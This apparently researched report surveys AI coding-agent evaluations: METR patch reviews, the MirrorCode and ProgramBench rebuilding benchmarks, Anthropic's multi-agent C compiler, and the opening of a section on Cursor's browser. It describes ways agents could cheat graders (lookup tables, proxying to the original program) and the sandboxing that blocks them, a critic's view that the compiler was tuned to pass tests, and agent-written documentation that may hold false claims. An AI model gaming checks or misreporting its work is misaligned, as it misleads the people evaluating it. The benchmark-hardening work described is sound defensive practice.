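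An overall benchmark score can hide a weakness in one field. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers 11 fields, including software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3% overall in late November, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls it bad at software engineering.

Epoch also left at least one success out of its trial, a simple chart-making task that it dropped because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

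### How much work does a rejected patch need?

A rejected patch may still be useful. OpenAI points out that open-source fixes often follow long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. The gold patches had already been through review, while the agents' patches were first drafts. METR accepts this point. It doesn't claim its results show a basic limit on what agents can do, and it thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems.

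In the 2025 study, METR's staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch fit to merge, and at least 15 minutes for each one. The average for all 15 patches was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 for those that failed the tests. Since the original work took 1.3 hours on average, a passing patch might have saved much of the effort. But these are guesses about four passing patches, by people who didn't maintain the projects.

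The 2026 figures suggest that many of the rejected patches were not close to acceptable. Maintainers rated only about a third of the agents' passing patches that they rejected as at least 80% of the way to acceptable. However, a rating of 70% could mean ten minutes of tedious corrections or a complete redesign, and METR didn't measure how long the repairs would take.

FrontierCode offers some evidence that clearer instructions are not enough. It gives agents the project's guidelines on tests and style from the start, and the best models still lose more than half the points. But Cognition chose difficult tasks, and the guidelines don't cover everything. For example, the published instructions for the `LOG_WARNING()` task don't explain how to handle a warning that runs over several lines.

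None of these studies tests the most natural remedy, which is to send the reviewer's comments back to the agent for another try. An agent that can fix a failing test after reading the error message could presumably fix many of the faults a maintainer points out. A useful experiment would measure how many rounds this takes and how much of the maintainer's time it uses. METR proposes a similar experiment, comparing how long agents and people take to produce a finished patch.

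The maintainer's time matters because somebody has to find the faults before the agent can fix them. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. METR thinks this result is slightly less surprising given that code can pass the tests without satisfying a maintainer. The trial used models that are now old, so it is weak evidence about how much time developers save or lose by using AI today.

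How much this matters also depends on the project. The projects METR studied in 2025 are large, have hundreds of contributors and need high standards to stay manageable. Someone who wants a script to rename a folder of photographs can ignore most of what a maintainer would complain about. METR thinks it somewhat unlikely that documentation and tidy code will become less important once agents do most of the maintenance, because they seem useful to anyone, human or AI, who has to keep working on a program as it grows.

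## Can agents rebuild a whole program from its behaviour?

Agents can rebuild many small and medium-sized programs exactly, and some bigger ones almost exactly, if they can run the original and compare their own version with it. Most of the evidence comes from MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI and METR developed. In MirrorCode the agent has to write a whole program from scratch, whereas in SWE-bench it changes a program that other people designed.

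METR funded the work and announced preliminary results in April 2026 as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. The full benchmark and paper followed in June.

### How the agent works out what to write

All the MirrorCode programs run from the command line, where a user types a command and the program prints text. The agent gets the program's documentation, a sample of the tests, and a copy of the original program. It can run the copy on any input and see the output, but it can't read the code.

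An invented example shows what this involves. Suppose the original program edits evolutionary trees. Biologists write these as nested brackets, with a number after each name for the length of the branch:

```
((human:6,chimp:6):2,gorilla:8);
```

Here humans and chimps share a branch of length 2 and then separate for another 6. The documentation mentions a command that removes a species, but it doesn't explain what happens to the branches left behind. If the chimp goes, the program might keep the human's two branches separate or join them into one. The agent runs the command on the original and gets this:

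```
(human:8,gorilla:8);
```

The original evidently joins the branches and adds their lengths. The agent writes code that does the same, then tries awkward cases, such as a species that isn't in the tree or a branch with no length. It repeats this process for every command in the program.

The copy has to print exactly what the original prints, including error messages. If it printed the length of the human's branch as `8.0` instead of `8`, it would fail that test, even though the difference wouldn't matter to a biologist.

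Epoch AI uses a simple harness with a command line, a text editor and a tool that grades the agent's current code on the visible tests without ending the session. When the record of the work gets too long for the model, the harness condenses it, much as Codex does. The agent has no internet access, so it can't download the original program's source code or other people's libraries.

Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. Some come from the original project's test suite, some use real data, and a language model helped write others. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the copy passes every test.

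### Why shortcuts don't work

An agent could try to pass without writing a real program by building a lookup table, which stores the correct output for each sample input. For the tree above, the table would list `(human:8,gorilla:8);` as the output for removing the chimp. This would pass every visible test, but it would fail on any tree that isn't in the table. On average, 34% of a program's tests are hidden, so a lookup table would pass about two-thirds of all the tests and fail the task.

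An even easier cheat would be to write a few lines of code that pass every command to the original program and print its output, which would always be right. Epoch AI prevents this by grading the agent's code in a separate sandbox that doesn't contain the original program.

The separate sandbox also keeps the agent away from the grader, as in the later versions of Terminal-Bench. The grader compares the text that the two programs printed. Epoch AI tested these defenses by telling agents to cheat their way to a high score, and none managed it with the current harness. That is good evidence that the obvious tricks don't work, though a more capable model might find a new one.

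### The programs, the languages and the budgets

The 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters (programs that run code written in a particular language), and tools for bioinformatics, cryptography and compression. Epoch AI classifies ten of them as small, such as `uuid`, which makes identification codes, and the other 15 as medium or large.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, a newsletter on AI research, gives the sizes of three of them. The bioinformatics program gotree has about 16,000 lines of code, Apple's configuration language pkl has 61,000, and `qsv_select`, which picks out and reorders columns in a table, has 87,000. That last count is surprisingly high for such a simple task and presumably includes the larger toolkit that the command belongs to. The number of lines is therefore only a rough guide to how much an agent has to rebuild.

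Epoch AI also specifies which of six languages the agent must write in, so the 22 released programs make 132 tasks. One of the six is Ada, which Epoch AI classes as a low-resource language because models have seen relatively little of it. An agent that can rebuild a program in both Go and Ada probably understands what the program does, and isn't only good at producing familiar Go code.

MirrorCode's budgets are far larger than usual. Mantell and Stewart point out that many coding benchmarks spend $1 to $10 on each task, and the runs last minutes or at most hours. In MirrorCode, each attempt at a small or medium program could use up to a billion tokens, and no attempt had a time limit. One attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600.

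Meta's ProgramBench, a second benchmark with the same basic design, shows how much an agent's budget might matter. Released in May 2026, it has 200 programs, ranging from small utilities to the video tool FFmpeg and the database SQLite. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which introduces a revised set of 50 tasks, Meta limits each agent to 1,000 steps and six hours. The best-known MirrorCode result took 14 hours, so Meta's time limit would have stopped that run less than halfway through.

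### gotree in 14 hours

That result is Claude Opus 4.7's copy of gotree, which reads and edits evolutionary trees like the one above. The original is written in Go and has more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer working without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

The best copies passed 2,000 of gotree's 2,001 tests. The one they failed covers an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates attached to a tree. Under the benchmark's rule, that one failed test makes its best-known result a failure. Epoch AI calls this "near-perfect", which seems fair. If gotree has the average share of hidden tests, about 680 of its tests were hidden, and the best copies failed at most one of them.

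The human estimate is much less certain than the agent's time. It is a judgment about how long the job would take, not a recorded time, and it ranges from 80 to 680 hours, assuming 40-hour weeks. By that estimate, the agent was between 6 and 49 times as fast, a range too wide to support any precise claim about productivity.

Even if the lowest estimate were double the true time, and a good engineer could rebuild gotree in a week, the agent would still have been faster and cheaper. The agent would have taken about a third of the time. At an assumed $60 an hour, the engineer's week would cost $2,400, almost ten times what Epoch AI paid for the run.

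A better reason for caution is that the estimate compares the agent with a person working under the benchmark's rules, and people rarely do this job that way. An engineer who needed gotree in another language would translate its public source code, which should be much quicker than working out what more than 40 commands do by running them.

Clark quotes the paper as saying that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree in several languages, for $100 to $400 each time.

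### Results by model and size

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives the overall results from June:

| Model | Solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 32% |

Epoch AI says the best models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. The leading score nearly doubled in a year. Stronger models than these three have come out since June, so the figures are slightly out of date.

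Much of the 56% comes from the small programs. If every program counts equally, the ten small ones are worth 40 points. If Opus 4.7 solved them every time, it must have solved about 27% of the medium and large ones to reach 56%, or more if it failed on some small ones. Its success rate on the bigger programs was therefore probably well below 56%.

The results look better when counted by program instead of by attempt. Of the 25 programs, 17 had at least one perfect copy, counting all models and languages. Only ten programs are small, so at least seven of those 17 are medium or large. Another four programs had a copy that passed more than 99% of the tests. Counting by program shows what agents can do at their best, but solve rates are more useful to someone who needs a particular program rebuilt and can pay for only one attempt.

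It is unclear whether any model has solved a large program. The Decoder reports that none did, but the passage Clark quotes from the paper says that agents successfully rebuilt programs even larger than gotree, and gives Opus 4.7's copy of pkl as an example. The two accounts probably define success differently. The paper also calls gotree a success, though no copy of it passed every test, so the copy of pkl may also have passed nearly every test, but not all.

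Failed copies usually pass at least 90% of the tests, according to The Decoder. How useful such a copy would be depends on which tests it fails. A copy that fails only because of spacing in its error messages is nearly finished, but one that fails on a command people use every day isn't much good to them.

Results were weaker on ProgramBench, which has larger programs and a shorter time limit. Vals AI found that the top models passed at least half of the hidden tests on most of the benchmark's 200 tasks. Many tasks had at least one model that passed at least 95% of the tests, but only some had a complete solution. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to say how much of the gap is due to the shorter time limit.

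More capable models are not always more expensive to run. On the same MirrorCode tasks, GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1.

### What defeated every model

For four of the 25 programs, no copy passed even 99% of the tests. Models did worst on ruff, which checks Python code for mistakes and tidies its layout. They also did badly on `giac_subset`, part of a mathematics package, and on mailauth, which checks whether an email came from the address shown as its sender.

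The published summaries don't explain these failures, but one reason may be that the programs have so many rules to discover. A tool like ruff needs a separate rule for each kind of mistake, and to format code it must also handle nearly every way of writing Python. An agent can find a rule only by trying an input that triggers it, so it could easily miss some.

With a mathematics package, exact matching may be part of the problem. The expressions (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 are equal, but a copy that prints the second where the original prints the first will fail the test. To pass, an agent has to work out which form the original prints in every case, which is harder than getting the mathematics right. So some copies may fail because of how they are graded, even if they would be useful.

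mailauth is harder to account for. Checking an email's origin relies on cryptographic signatures, and an agent that can't download a library may have to write more of that code itself. A small mistake in it would make every signature check fail.

### The leaderboard and the paper use different rules

Epoch AI also runs a regularly updated leaderboard. The leaderboard uses a different selection of tasks and different limits, and Epoch AI warns that its scores are not directly comparable with the paper's.

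| | June paper | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | All 25 | The 15 medium and large ones |
| Languages | All six for small and medium programs | Two, usually Go and Ada |
| Tokens per attempt | 1 billion, except on large programs | 10 billion |
| Time limit | None | 7 days |

The leaderboard tries each of its 30 tasks three times and averages the results for each program.

Dropping the small programs should lower a model's score, perhaps by a lot, while the extra tokens should help on the medium ones. The time limit could also matter, because it would have stopped the 19-day run little more than a third of the way through. On the rough calculation above, a newer model that scored 50% on the leaderboard would probably be a large improvement on Opus 4.7, even though Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the paper.

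### Could the models be remembering the originals?

The original programs are open source, so their code is probably in the models' training data. SWE-bench has the same weakness, but memorization could help more here, because a model that had memorized gotree's code would have the design of the whole program, not just a few changed lines.

Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models had memorized them. Agents rebuilt several programs that passed the screen and failed to rebuild some that showed evidence of memorization. Epoch AI concludes that memorization doesn't dominate the results but may still contribute to them.

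The first half of that finding is more useful. If agents can rebuild programs they show no sign of remembering, they must be able to do much of the work themselves. The failures on memorized programs are weaker evidence, because the programs likely to appear most often in training data are the best-known ones, which also tend to be big and complicated. Memory could help an agent a good deal with such a program without being enough to finish it.

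A screen can also miss memorised code. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* that most checks look for overlapping text, but code can keep the same logic with quite different wording and structure. A model could therefore have memorised how gotree removes a species from a tree without being able to reproduce a line of gotree's code. This kind of memorisation could still help an agent that has to write in another language, even though it can't simply copy the original.

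Vetto, however, argues that a model that has seen a program can't necessarily recall it when needed. It compares this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B often can't say what B is. A model may have learned what a piece of code does, but these tasks require it to work back from the behaviour to the code. Vetto doesn't present this analogy as proof, but agents do seem to rely heavily on experiment. The four leading agents in the ProgramBench paper used between 23% and 34% of their actions to run the original program and see how it behaved, which an agent that remembered the code well would have less need to do.

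Epoch AI expects the results to carry over to programs that models have never seen. That seems likely for programs of moderate size, given the successes on those that passed the screen, but nobody has measured how much lower the scores would be. Measuring this would require testing models on programs whose code has never been public. Epoch AI keeps three of its 25 programs private, which stops companies from training on those tasks but doesn't help if a model was already trained on the original code.

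### How often does anyone have a specification this good?

In MirrorCode, the original program, its documentation and the sample tests together define precisely what the agent's software should do. When the agent is unsure about something, it can run the original to see the correct behaviour. Programmers hardly ever have an original to check against. When a company wants software that doesn't exist yet, the people who asked for it may not have decided what it should do in unusual cases.

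Results from SWE-CoWork's simulated company and Hong's trial of real work at Epoch AI suggest that agents do much worse when they have to find this out from people or context.

Some ordinary software work resembles MirrorCode. Companies often want to move a working system off old technology and need a replacement that behaves the same way, so the old system can serve as the reference. The software migrations that Anthropic credits to its newest models may be partly of this kind. An engineer doing a migration can normally read the old code too, which should make the job easier than a MirrorCode task. MirrorCode also rewards an agent for reproducing the original's bugs, which the engineer may not want to copy.

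Agents in Anthropic's C compiler project had a similar reference, since they could compare their compiler with GCC, an established one. Agents that clone a commercial product can at least look at the original, but they usually don't have thousands of tests to check the result.

A commenter on Mantell and Stewart's newsletter made a different objection, arguing that most of the programs are collections of standard, separate functions with little overall design, so an agent can finish them piece by piece without planning a large system.

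This objection is partly right. An agent can build and check gotree's 40-odd commands more or less one at a time. But the commands all have to read and store trees in the same way, so a bad early decision about that would cause trouble in every one of them. The objection is also weaker for an interpreter such as pkl, where each language feature has to work with the others.

The grading can't resolve the disagreement, because it is based only on what the program prints. Epoch AI is right that an agent has to devise a structure for the whole program, but a messy structure doesn't lower the agent's score. A copy of gotree could repeat the same tree-reading code 40 times and still pass 2,000 tests. One way to test the structure would be to ask a second agent, or a person, to add a new command to the finished copy and see how much of the existing code they had to change.

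## What did agents achieve when told to write a C compiler?

In February 2026, Anthropic published a C compiler that 16 agents had written in two weeks for just under $20,000. It could build the Linux kernel and many other large programs. But the programs it compiled usually ran slowly, and outside testers soon found basic mistakes in the compiler.

### What a compiler does

A processor can't run C directly. It runs machine code, a series of numeric instructions for tiny steps such as adding two numbers. harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) divides the translation into four stages, which one invented line of C can illustrate:

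```c
cost = price * quantity + 5;
```

1. The **preprocessor** copies in any other files that the program refers to and expands its abbreviations.
2. The **compiler** proper parses the line, which means working out its structure. Here it has to recognize that the multiplication comes before the addition. It rewrites the line in an intermediate form, as steps that don't depend on the type of processor: `t1 = price * quantity`, then `t2 = t1 + 5`. It looks for ways to make these steps faster, and then turns them into assembly language, a readable list of instructions for one type of processor.
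3. The **assembler** converts each instruction into machine code.
4. The **linker** joins all the pieces into one program and fills in the address of everything that one piece uses from another.

People often call the whole set a compiler, so a claim to have written one can cover more or less of the work.

Much of the second stage is about making the program run fast. A processor has a few very fast storage slots, called registers, and a good compiler keeps the most heavily used values there. If a compiler instead keeps moving them to and from main memory, the program still gives the right answer but runs more slowly.

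### Sixteen agents in an endless loop

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes an experiment in which he had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler in Rust.

Carlini ran each agent in a short script that started a new session whenever the previous one ended, so that the agents wouldn't stop to wait for a user. He prompted each agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, decide what to do next and continue until the compiler was perfect. The script never stopped by itself, but one agent accidentally ran a command that shut down its own script.

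The agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions in two weeks, taking in 2 billion tokens and producing 140 million. The average session took in about a million tokens, produced 70,000 and cost $10. The agents had no internet access and could use no outside code except Rust's standard library. The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines of code.

Each agent worked on its own copy of a shared repository. To claim a task, it added a text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a folder called `current_tasks`. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the program that manages the repository, forced the second to choose a different one. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, sent the result to the shared repository and deleted the text file. The changes often conflicted, but Carlini found that the agents could resolve the conflicts.

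No agent was in charge, and Carlini gave them no other way to communicate. Most of the time an agent simply took the next obvious problem. (By November, an Anthropic team of 1,000 agents was claiming tasks through a shared database, according to Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*.)

Carlini gave some agents special roles. One combined duplicate code, because models often rewrite something the project already has. A second made the compiler faster, and a third worked on the speed of the programs it produced. A fourth criticized the design as a Rust programmer would and reorganized the code, and a fifth maintained the documentation.

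### Tests written for an agent to read

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and other feedback. The agents would work on whatever helped them pass the tests, so if a test was faulty, they could end up solving the wrong problem. He found good test suites for existing compilers, wrote scripts that built real open-source programs, and added tests when he noticed the agents making a particular kind of mistake.

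He also made the tests print only a few lines and save the details in a file, to leave more of the model's limited context window for the work itself. Each error went on one line with the word ERROR so that a simple text search would find it.

The agents couldn't track time and would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always ran the same sample, so it could tell when its latest change had broken something. The samples differed between agents so that together they covered all the tests.

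Every session started with no memory of the earlier ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes on the state of the project and update them often.

Near the end, the agents began to break old features almost every time they added a new one. Carlini set up continuous integration with stricter rules to keep out changes that broke working code. This helped but didn't solve the problem, which is one reason he thinks the project had nearly reached the limit of the model's abilities.

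### The bug that stopped everyone

The work was easy to share at first because a test suite has hundreds of separate tests, so each agent could work on a different failure. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent took a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Lua, and tried to get it to compile.

The Linux kernel was harder to divide among the agents because it is one enormous program. All sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes, so they got no more done than one agent would have.

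Carlini's solution used GCC, the long-established compiler that normally builds Linux. Different compilers can compile different files of a C program, as long as the linker can join the results. He wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel didn't work, the fault was almost certainly in the files compiled by the new compiler.

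If the kernel crashes when the new compiler handles 100 of its files, an agent can switch 50 of them back to GCC and try again. If the kernel still crashes, at least one bad file is among the 50 still using the new compiler. If it works, the problem came from the 50 that were switched back. About seven rounds narrow 100 files to one. Meanwhile, another agent with a different random 100 will probably be working on a different bug.

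That method finds individual files that the compiler gets wrong. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and the agents needed a further search to find them.

This method works only because a correct C compiler already exists. A new language would have no existing compiler to swap in.

### What the human did

Carlini didn't write any of the compiler. According to the one human-written paragraph in *CCC*, Anthropic's public description of the project, nobody worked through bugs with Claude or gave it feedback on its code quality.

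But he made several decisions that the project depended on. His original requirements were for an optimizing compiler with no dependencies that was compatible with GCC, could build Linux and was suited to several types of processor. He left most of the design to the agents but specified an intermediate form in which the program sets each value only once, because this makes many optimizations easier. He also chose the agents' special roles, built and repaired the tests, and devised the GCC method when the agents were stuck.

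InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a user on X who made the same point, that the project still needed an engineer to keep redesigning the tests and finding ways around obstacles. That seems right. The agents wrote the code with remarkable independence, but Carlini did a good part of a technical manager's job, with unusual skill. The $20,000 covers only the tokens, not his time or whatever he spent on earlier attempts with older models.

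### Results and limits

Carlini reports that the compiler can build a working version of Linux 6.9 for x86 processors (used in most PCs), ARM processors (used in most phones) and RISC-V processors (a newer open design). It can also compile the databases SQLite, Postgres and Redis, the video tool FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture tests".

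He was frank about its limits:

- **It relies on GCC to start Linux on a PC.** PC processors start up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux needs a small piece of code to get out of it. The new compiler's version was over 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows 32. For this piece, the compiler calls GCC, which Carlini describes as cheating. The other two processor families don't have this problem.
- **The assembler and linker were unfinished.** The agents had started to write their own, but these still had bugs, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration.
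- **It can't compile everything.** It builds many projects, but Carlini doesn't consider it a replacement for a real compiler.
- **Its output is slow.** Even with every optimization turned on, Carlini found it less efficient than GCC's output with every optimization turned off.
- **Its own code is only reasonable,** and well below what an expert Rust programmer would write.

He tried hard to fix several of these and mostly didn't succeed.

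The agents kept working after the announcement. The project description now lists the compiler's own assembler and linker as the default. It says that Postgres, built with them, passes all 237 of its regression tests, that FFmpeg passes 7,331 checks on two types of processor, and that more than 150 other projects have compiled. However, Claude wrote almost all of the description, and the only paragraph written by a human warns that the documentation may contain false claims.

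The first outsiders to try the compiler had mixed results. Within hours, somebody reported that it couldn't compile the example in its own instructions, a program that prints a one-line greeting. On fresh installations of two common versions of Linux, it couldn't find some standard files that normally come with a compiler. The agents may have missed this fault if their machines already had those files where the compiler looked for them.

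The tester at harshanu.space then tried to build the kernel, using GCC for the 16-bit startup code and for the files already written in assembly language. The new compiler compiled all 2,844 C files without an error, but the linker reported about 40,000 errors and produced no kernel. This doesn't necessarily contradict Carlini, because his demonstration used GCC's assembler. This test seems to have used the new assembler for the C files, and Carlini had already described that assembler as buggy.

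### How slow is its output?

It depends a great deal on the program. Gnanasekaran, in *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, tried a simulator of a simple theoretical computer, and harshanu.space ran SQLite and a small program with 32 variables:

| Test program | Measured by | Compared with GCC, no optimization | Compared with GCC, normal optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine simulator | Gnanasekaran | 12% faster | 2.8 times as long |
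| Program with 32 variables | harshanu.space | 4.2 times as long | 42 times as long |
| SQLite, 42 operations | harshanu.space | 737 times as long | 1,242 times as long |

So Carlini's statement that the output is slower than unoptimized GCC's is true of the other two programs here, but not of every program.

A single operation accounted for about 98% of the SQLite test's running time of just over two hours. That operation, which found the rows of one table whose values don't appear in a second table, took 7,432 seconds, compared with 0.047 seconds for the GCC version. Without it, the slowdown would be closer to 10 times than 700.

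The tester's explanation is that the operation takes about a billion steps and the delay in each one adds up. But making every step ten times slower would make the whole operation ten times slower, not 158,000 times. An ordinary processor couldn't do a billion of these steps in 0.047 seconds anyway, so the GCC-compiled SQLite must have used a shortcut, perhaps an index lookup, that the version built with the new compiler didn't. If so, this looks less like ordinary slow code than like a subtle bug that leaves the answer correct but makes the program do far more work to get it.

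The ordinary slowness mainly comes from poor use of registers. In the code the tester examined, the new compiler kept copying values from memory into one register and then straight to another place in memory. Its optimization settings also do nothing. The SQLite program it produces is identical, byte for byte, whether the user asks for no optimization or a lot. GCC spends over seven minutes on SQLite at its normal setting, which makes the program run 1.7 times as fast.

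Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler* gives the broadest measurements. The article is an April Fools' joke, but its tests are serious. It covers eight C programs from SPEC CPU2017, a standard set for comparing processors. Compiled with the new compiler instead of GCC, the programs lost more than 70% of their performance on average, so a typical one took over three times as long to run. One of the eight crashed every time on an ARM processor.

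### How often does it get a program wrong?

A miscompilation, in which a compiler changes what a program does, is much worse than a slow program. It is hard to spot because the compiler gives no warning.

Regehr (2026) tested the compiler with Csmith and YARPGen, two tools from Regehr's research group for finding compiler bugs. Csmith writes random C programs, and the tester compiles each one with two compilers and compares the results. YARPGen also writes random programs, but works out in advance what each should print. In an earlier test posted on the project's GitHub page, the compiler got 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs wrong.

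One bug was that the compiler sometimes divided unsigned numbers by a constant using a fast method meant for signed ones. A signed 32-bit number can be negative and goes up to about 2.1 billion, while an unsigned one can't be negative and goes up to about 4.3 billion. One of Regehr's test programs, for example, contains the number 3,357,492,005. Treated as a signed number, it becomes −937,475,291, so dividing it by 3 would give about −312 million instead of about 1,119 million.

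*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011), the paper that introduced Csmith, found that every compiler tested silently produced wrong code for some valid programs. The researchers reported more than 325 bugs in three years. But Regehr considers the new compiler's bugs more basic. They are mistakes a programmer would make by not reading the C standard carefully, and he doesn't think his group ever found one like them in GCC.

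He then reduced each failing program to a few lines and gave it to another agent, OpenAI's Codex. Codex had no other guidance except GCC and LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, as references. After 11 fixes, he ran about 200,000 tests with each tool and found no more miscompilations.

This is fairly strong evidence that the compiler's design was sound. Regehr points out that the agents could have tailored it so closely to their own tests that nobody could make it work on other programs. Chris Lattner, who built the Clang compiler, had raised a similar concern in his review of the source code, *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026), arguing that several design choices aim at passing tests and that the compiler won't generalize well beyond them. For valid programs of the kind Csmith and YARPGen produce, however, a few small repairs were enough.

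A C compiler is supposed to reject programs that break the language's rules, but the one the agents wrote often doesn't. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), by an experienced compiler writer, found that it accepts arithmetic on structures (bundles of several values, which C doesn't allow you to add together) and two declarations of the same name in one place. Chips and Cheese also got it to compile code that mixed incompatible types, which GCC rejected. A programmer who relied on this compiler would lose one of the main ways to catch mistakes early.

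Shape of Code suggests that the model was trained mostly on code that compiles, so its training data contained few of the errors it was supposed to catch. The tests may also have contributed. If most of them were valid programs, agents had little reason to make their compilers reject invalid ones.

The same review found code for a common optimization meant to avoid calculating the same thing twice. The reviewer looked at the machine code from a few examples and found that the compiler was still calculating things twice. This fault is easy to miss because the program gives the right answer whether or not the optimization works.

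The experts were generally impressed that agents could write the compiler, but not by its quality. Lattner calls it a "competent textbook implementation", the sort a strong undergraduate team might produce early in a project. Regehr thinks many programmers couldn't write one this capable in six months, but that people who work on professional compilers wouldn't find it useful even as a prototype.

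### Was it really "from scratch"?

Carlini calls the compiler a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access and used no existing compiler code. Programmers traditionally use that term for work by people who have never seen the original, and the compiler doesn't meet that definition. The source code of GCC and LLVM is public, and Lattner has no doubt that Claude trained on it.

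Critics quoted by InfoQ complained that Anthropic had spent $20,000 to reproduce code it had already collected. Lattner believes Claude "effectively translated large swaths" of GCC and LLVM into Rust, but he finds it ridiculous to hold this against the compiler, since he learned from GCC himself when he built Clang. He takes the copyright question more seriously. Some observers found pieces that closely resemble existing code, including standard header files.

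Shape of Code's reviewer also suspected copying at first, because the code was so well organized. Searches for some of its comments found no matches. That makes large-scale word-for-word copying less likely, but code translated from another programming language would have new comments and could still follow the original closely.

The failure of earlier Claude models is better evidence that memorization isn't enough. GCC and LLVM were public long before any of these models existed, so the earlier models were probably trained on them too, yet those models failed at the same task. The newer model could assemble that knowledge into 100,000 lines of code that worked together, and fix the code when it didn't work.

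Still, knowing the textbook design must have helped the agents a great deal. Lattner sees nothing new in the compiler, and the experiment gives little idea of how well the agents would write a kind of program that nobody had written before.

Comparisons with the time people took are even harder to interpret. Some admirers compared the agents' two weeks with GCC's 37 years. Steven Sinofsky, formerly of Microsoft, replied that GCC already worked in 1987 for the C of its day, and that its developers spent the following decades keeping up with new languages, hardware and optimization methods. A commenter on Hacker News had spent nearly a decade at Google getting Clang to build Linux. That work is a closer comparison, but by 2026 the kernel already worked with two compilers, which presumably made it easier to add a third.

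### The same task with other models

Carlini tried the project on the whole Claude 4 series. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was the first whose compiler passed large test suites, but it couldn't build any large real program. About three months later, Opus 4.6 produced a compiler that could build the Linux kernel.

This is strikingly fast progress, but Carlini doesn't give scores for the earlier attempts or say whether they had the same budget, tests and harness. Some of the improvement may have come from his growing experience with the task.

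Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a rerun with a newer Claude model. The closest thing to one is *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), in which a university group in Hong Kong had agents write another C compiler in Rust, using DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap Chinese model. Manager agents divided the work by folder and checked each change before accepting it.

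| | Anthropic, February 2026 | Hong Kong group, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Time | Two weeks | 123 hours |
| Sessions | Nearly 2,000 | 1,019 recorded |
| Lines of Rust | About 100,000 | About 220,000 |
| Cost of tokens | Just under $20,000 | $44 |
| Largest program reported | Linux kernel | SQLite |

The second compiler passed all 220 cases in one standard test suite and 32 of 36 in another. On a fixed set of 100 Csmith programs, it originally handled 61 correctly and miscompiled six. The agents then used those same programs to repair it, after which it handled 93 correctly and timed out on the other seven, which timed out with Clang too. Anthropic's original compiler had 14 miscompilations, but because the second compiler was repaired using the test programs, it is fairer to compare it with Regehr's repaired version of Anthropic's compiler,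 which did at least as well on far more tests.

A cost about 450 times lower is extraordinary, even though the two projects aren't equivalent. Huang and colleagues asked for a compiler that supported only two closely related types of processor. They don't report how fast the compiled programs run, and they don't report building Linux, which was the hardest part of Carlini's project. By August, Anthropic's compiler had also been public for six months, so it might have been in the newer model's training data.

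In November, a single agent finished a small version of the job that Carlini's agents had left incomplete. As part of a project to build a small operating system, Monperrus (2026), in *TinyMonOS*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write an assembler, a C compiler and a linker. The three programs total about 6,400 lines and took 6.2 hours of agent activity. They handle a reduced form of C, with no numbers longer than 32 bits.

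GCC compiled these tools once. The tools then compiled their own source code, and the resulting version compiled it again. The last two versions were identical, which shows the tools could reproduce themselves without GCC. This doesn't prove they were correct, because a compiler can make the same mistake every time. Monperrus counted 91 bugs that the agent found and fixed in the assembler, compiler and linker. One bug made the compiler read the code for a backspace as the letter b. Nothing crashed, but typing a b in the finished system deleted the previous character.

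## What did agents achieve when told to build a web browser?

In January 2026, Cursor published FastRender, a web browser that a swarm of its coding agents had written, mostly in one week. At first, outsiders couldn't build it. After Cursor updated the code, outsiders could view real web pages with it, slowly and with visible mistakes, but couldn't run JavaScript. Even some close observers were surprised that agents had got so far, though the browser fell well short of what Cursor's chief executive had described.

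### What a browser engine does

The engine is the part of a browser that turns a page's code into a picture on the screen. An invented page from an online shop shows the main steps:

```html
<style> p { color: red; width: 200px; } </style>
<p>Only <b>three</b> left in stock</p>
<script> document.querySelector("b").textContent = "two"; </script>
```

1. The engine **parses** the HTML, the language that describes a page's content, and builds a tree called the DOM. Here, a paragraph contains some text, a bold word and some more text.
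2. It **applies the CSS**, the language that controls a page's appearance. The rule makes the paragraph red and 200 pixels wide. The bold word inherits the color but not the width, and the engine has to get this right for every setting.
3. It **lays out** the page by calculating the size and position of everything, including where each line of text breaks.
4. It **paints** the letters, colors and images.
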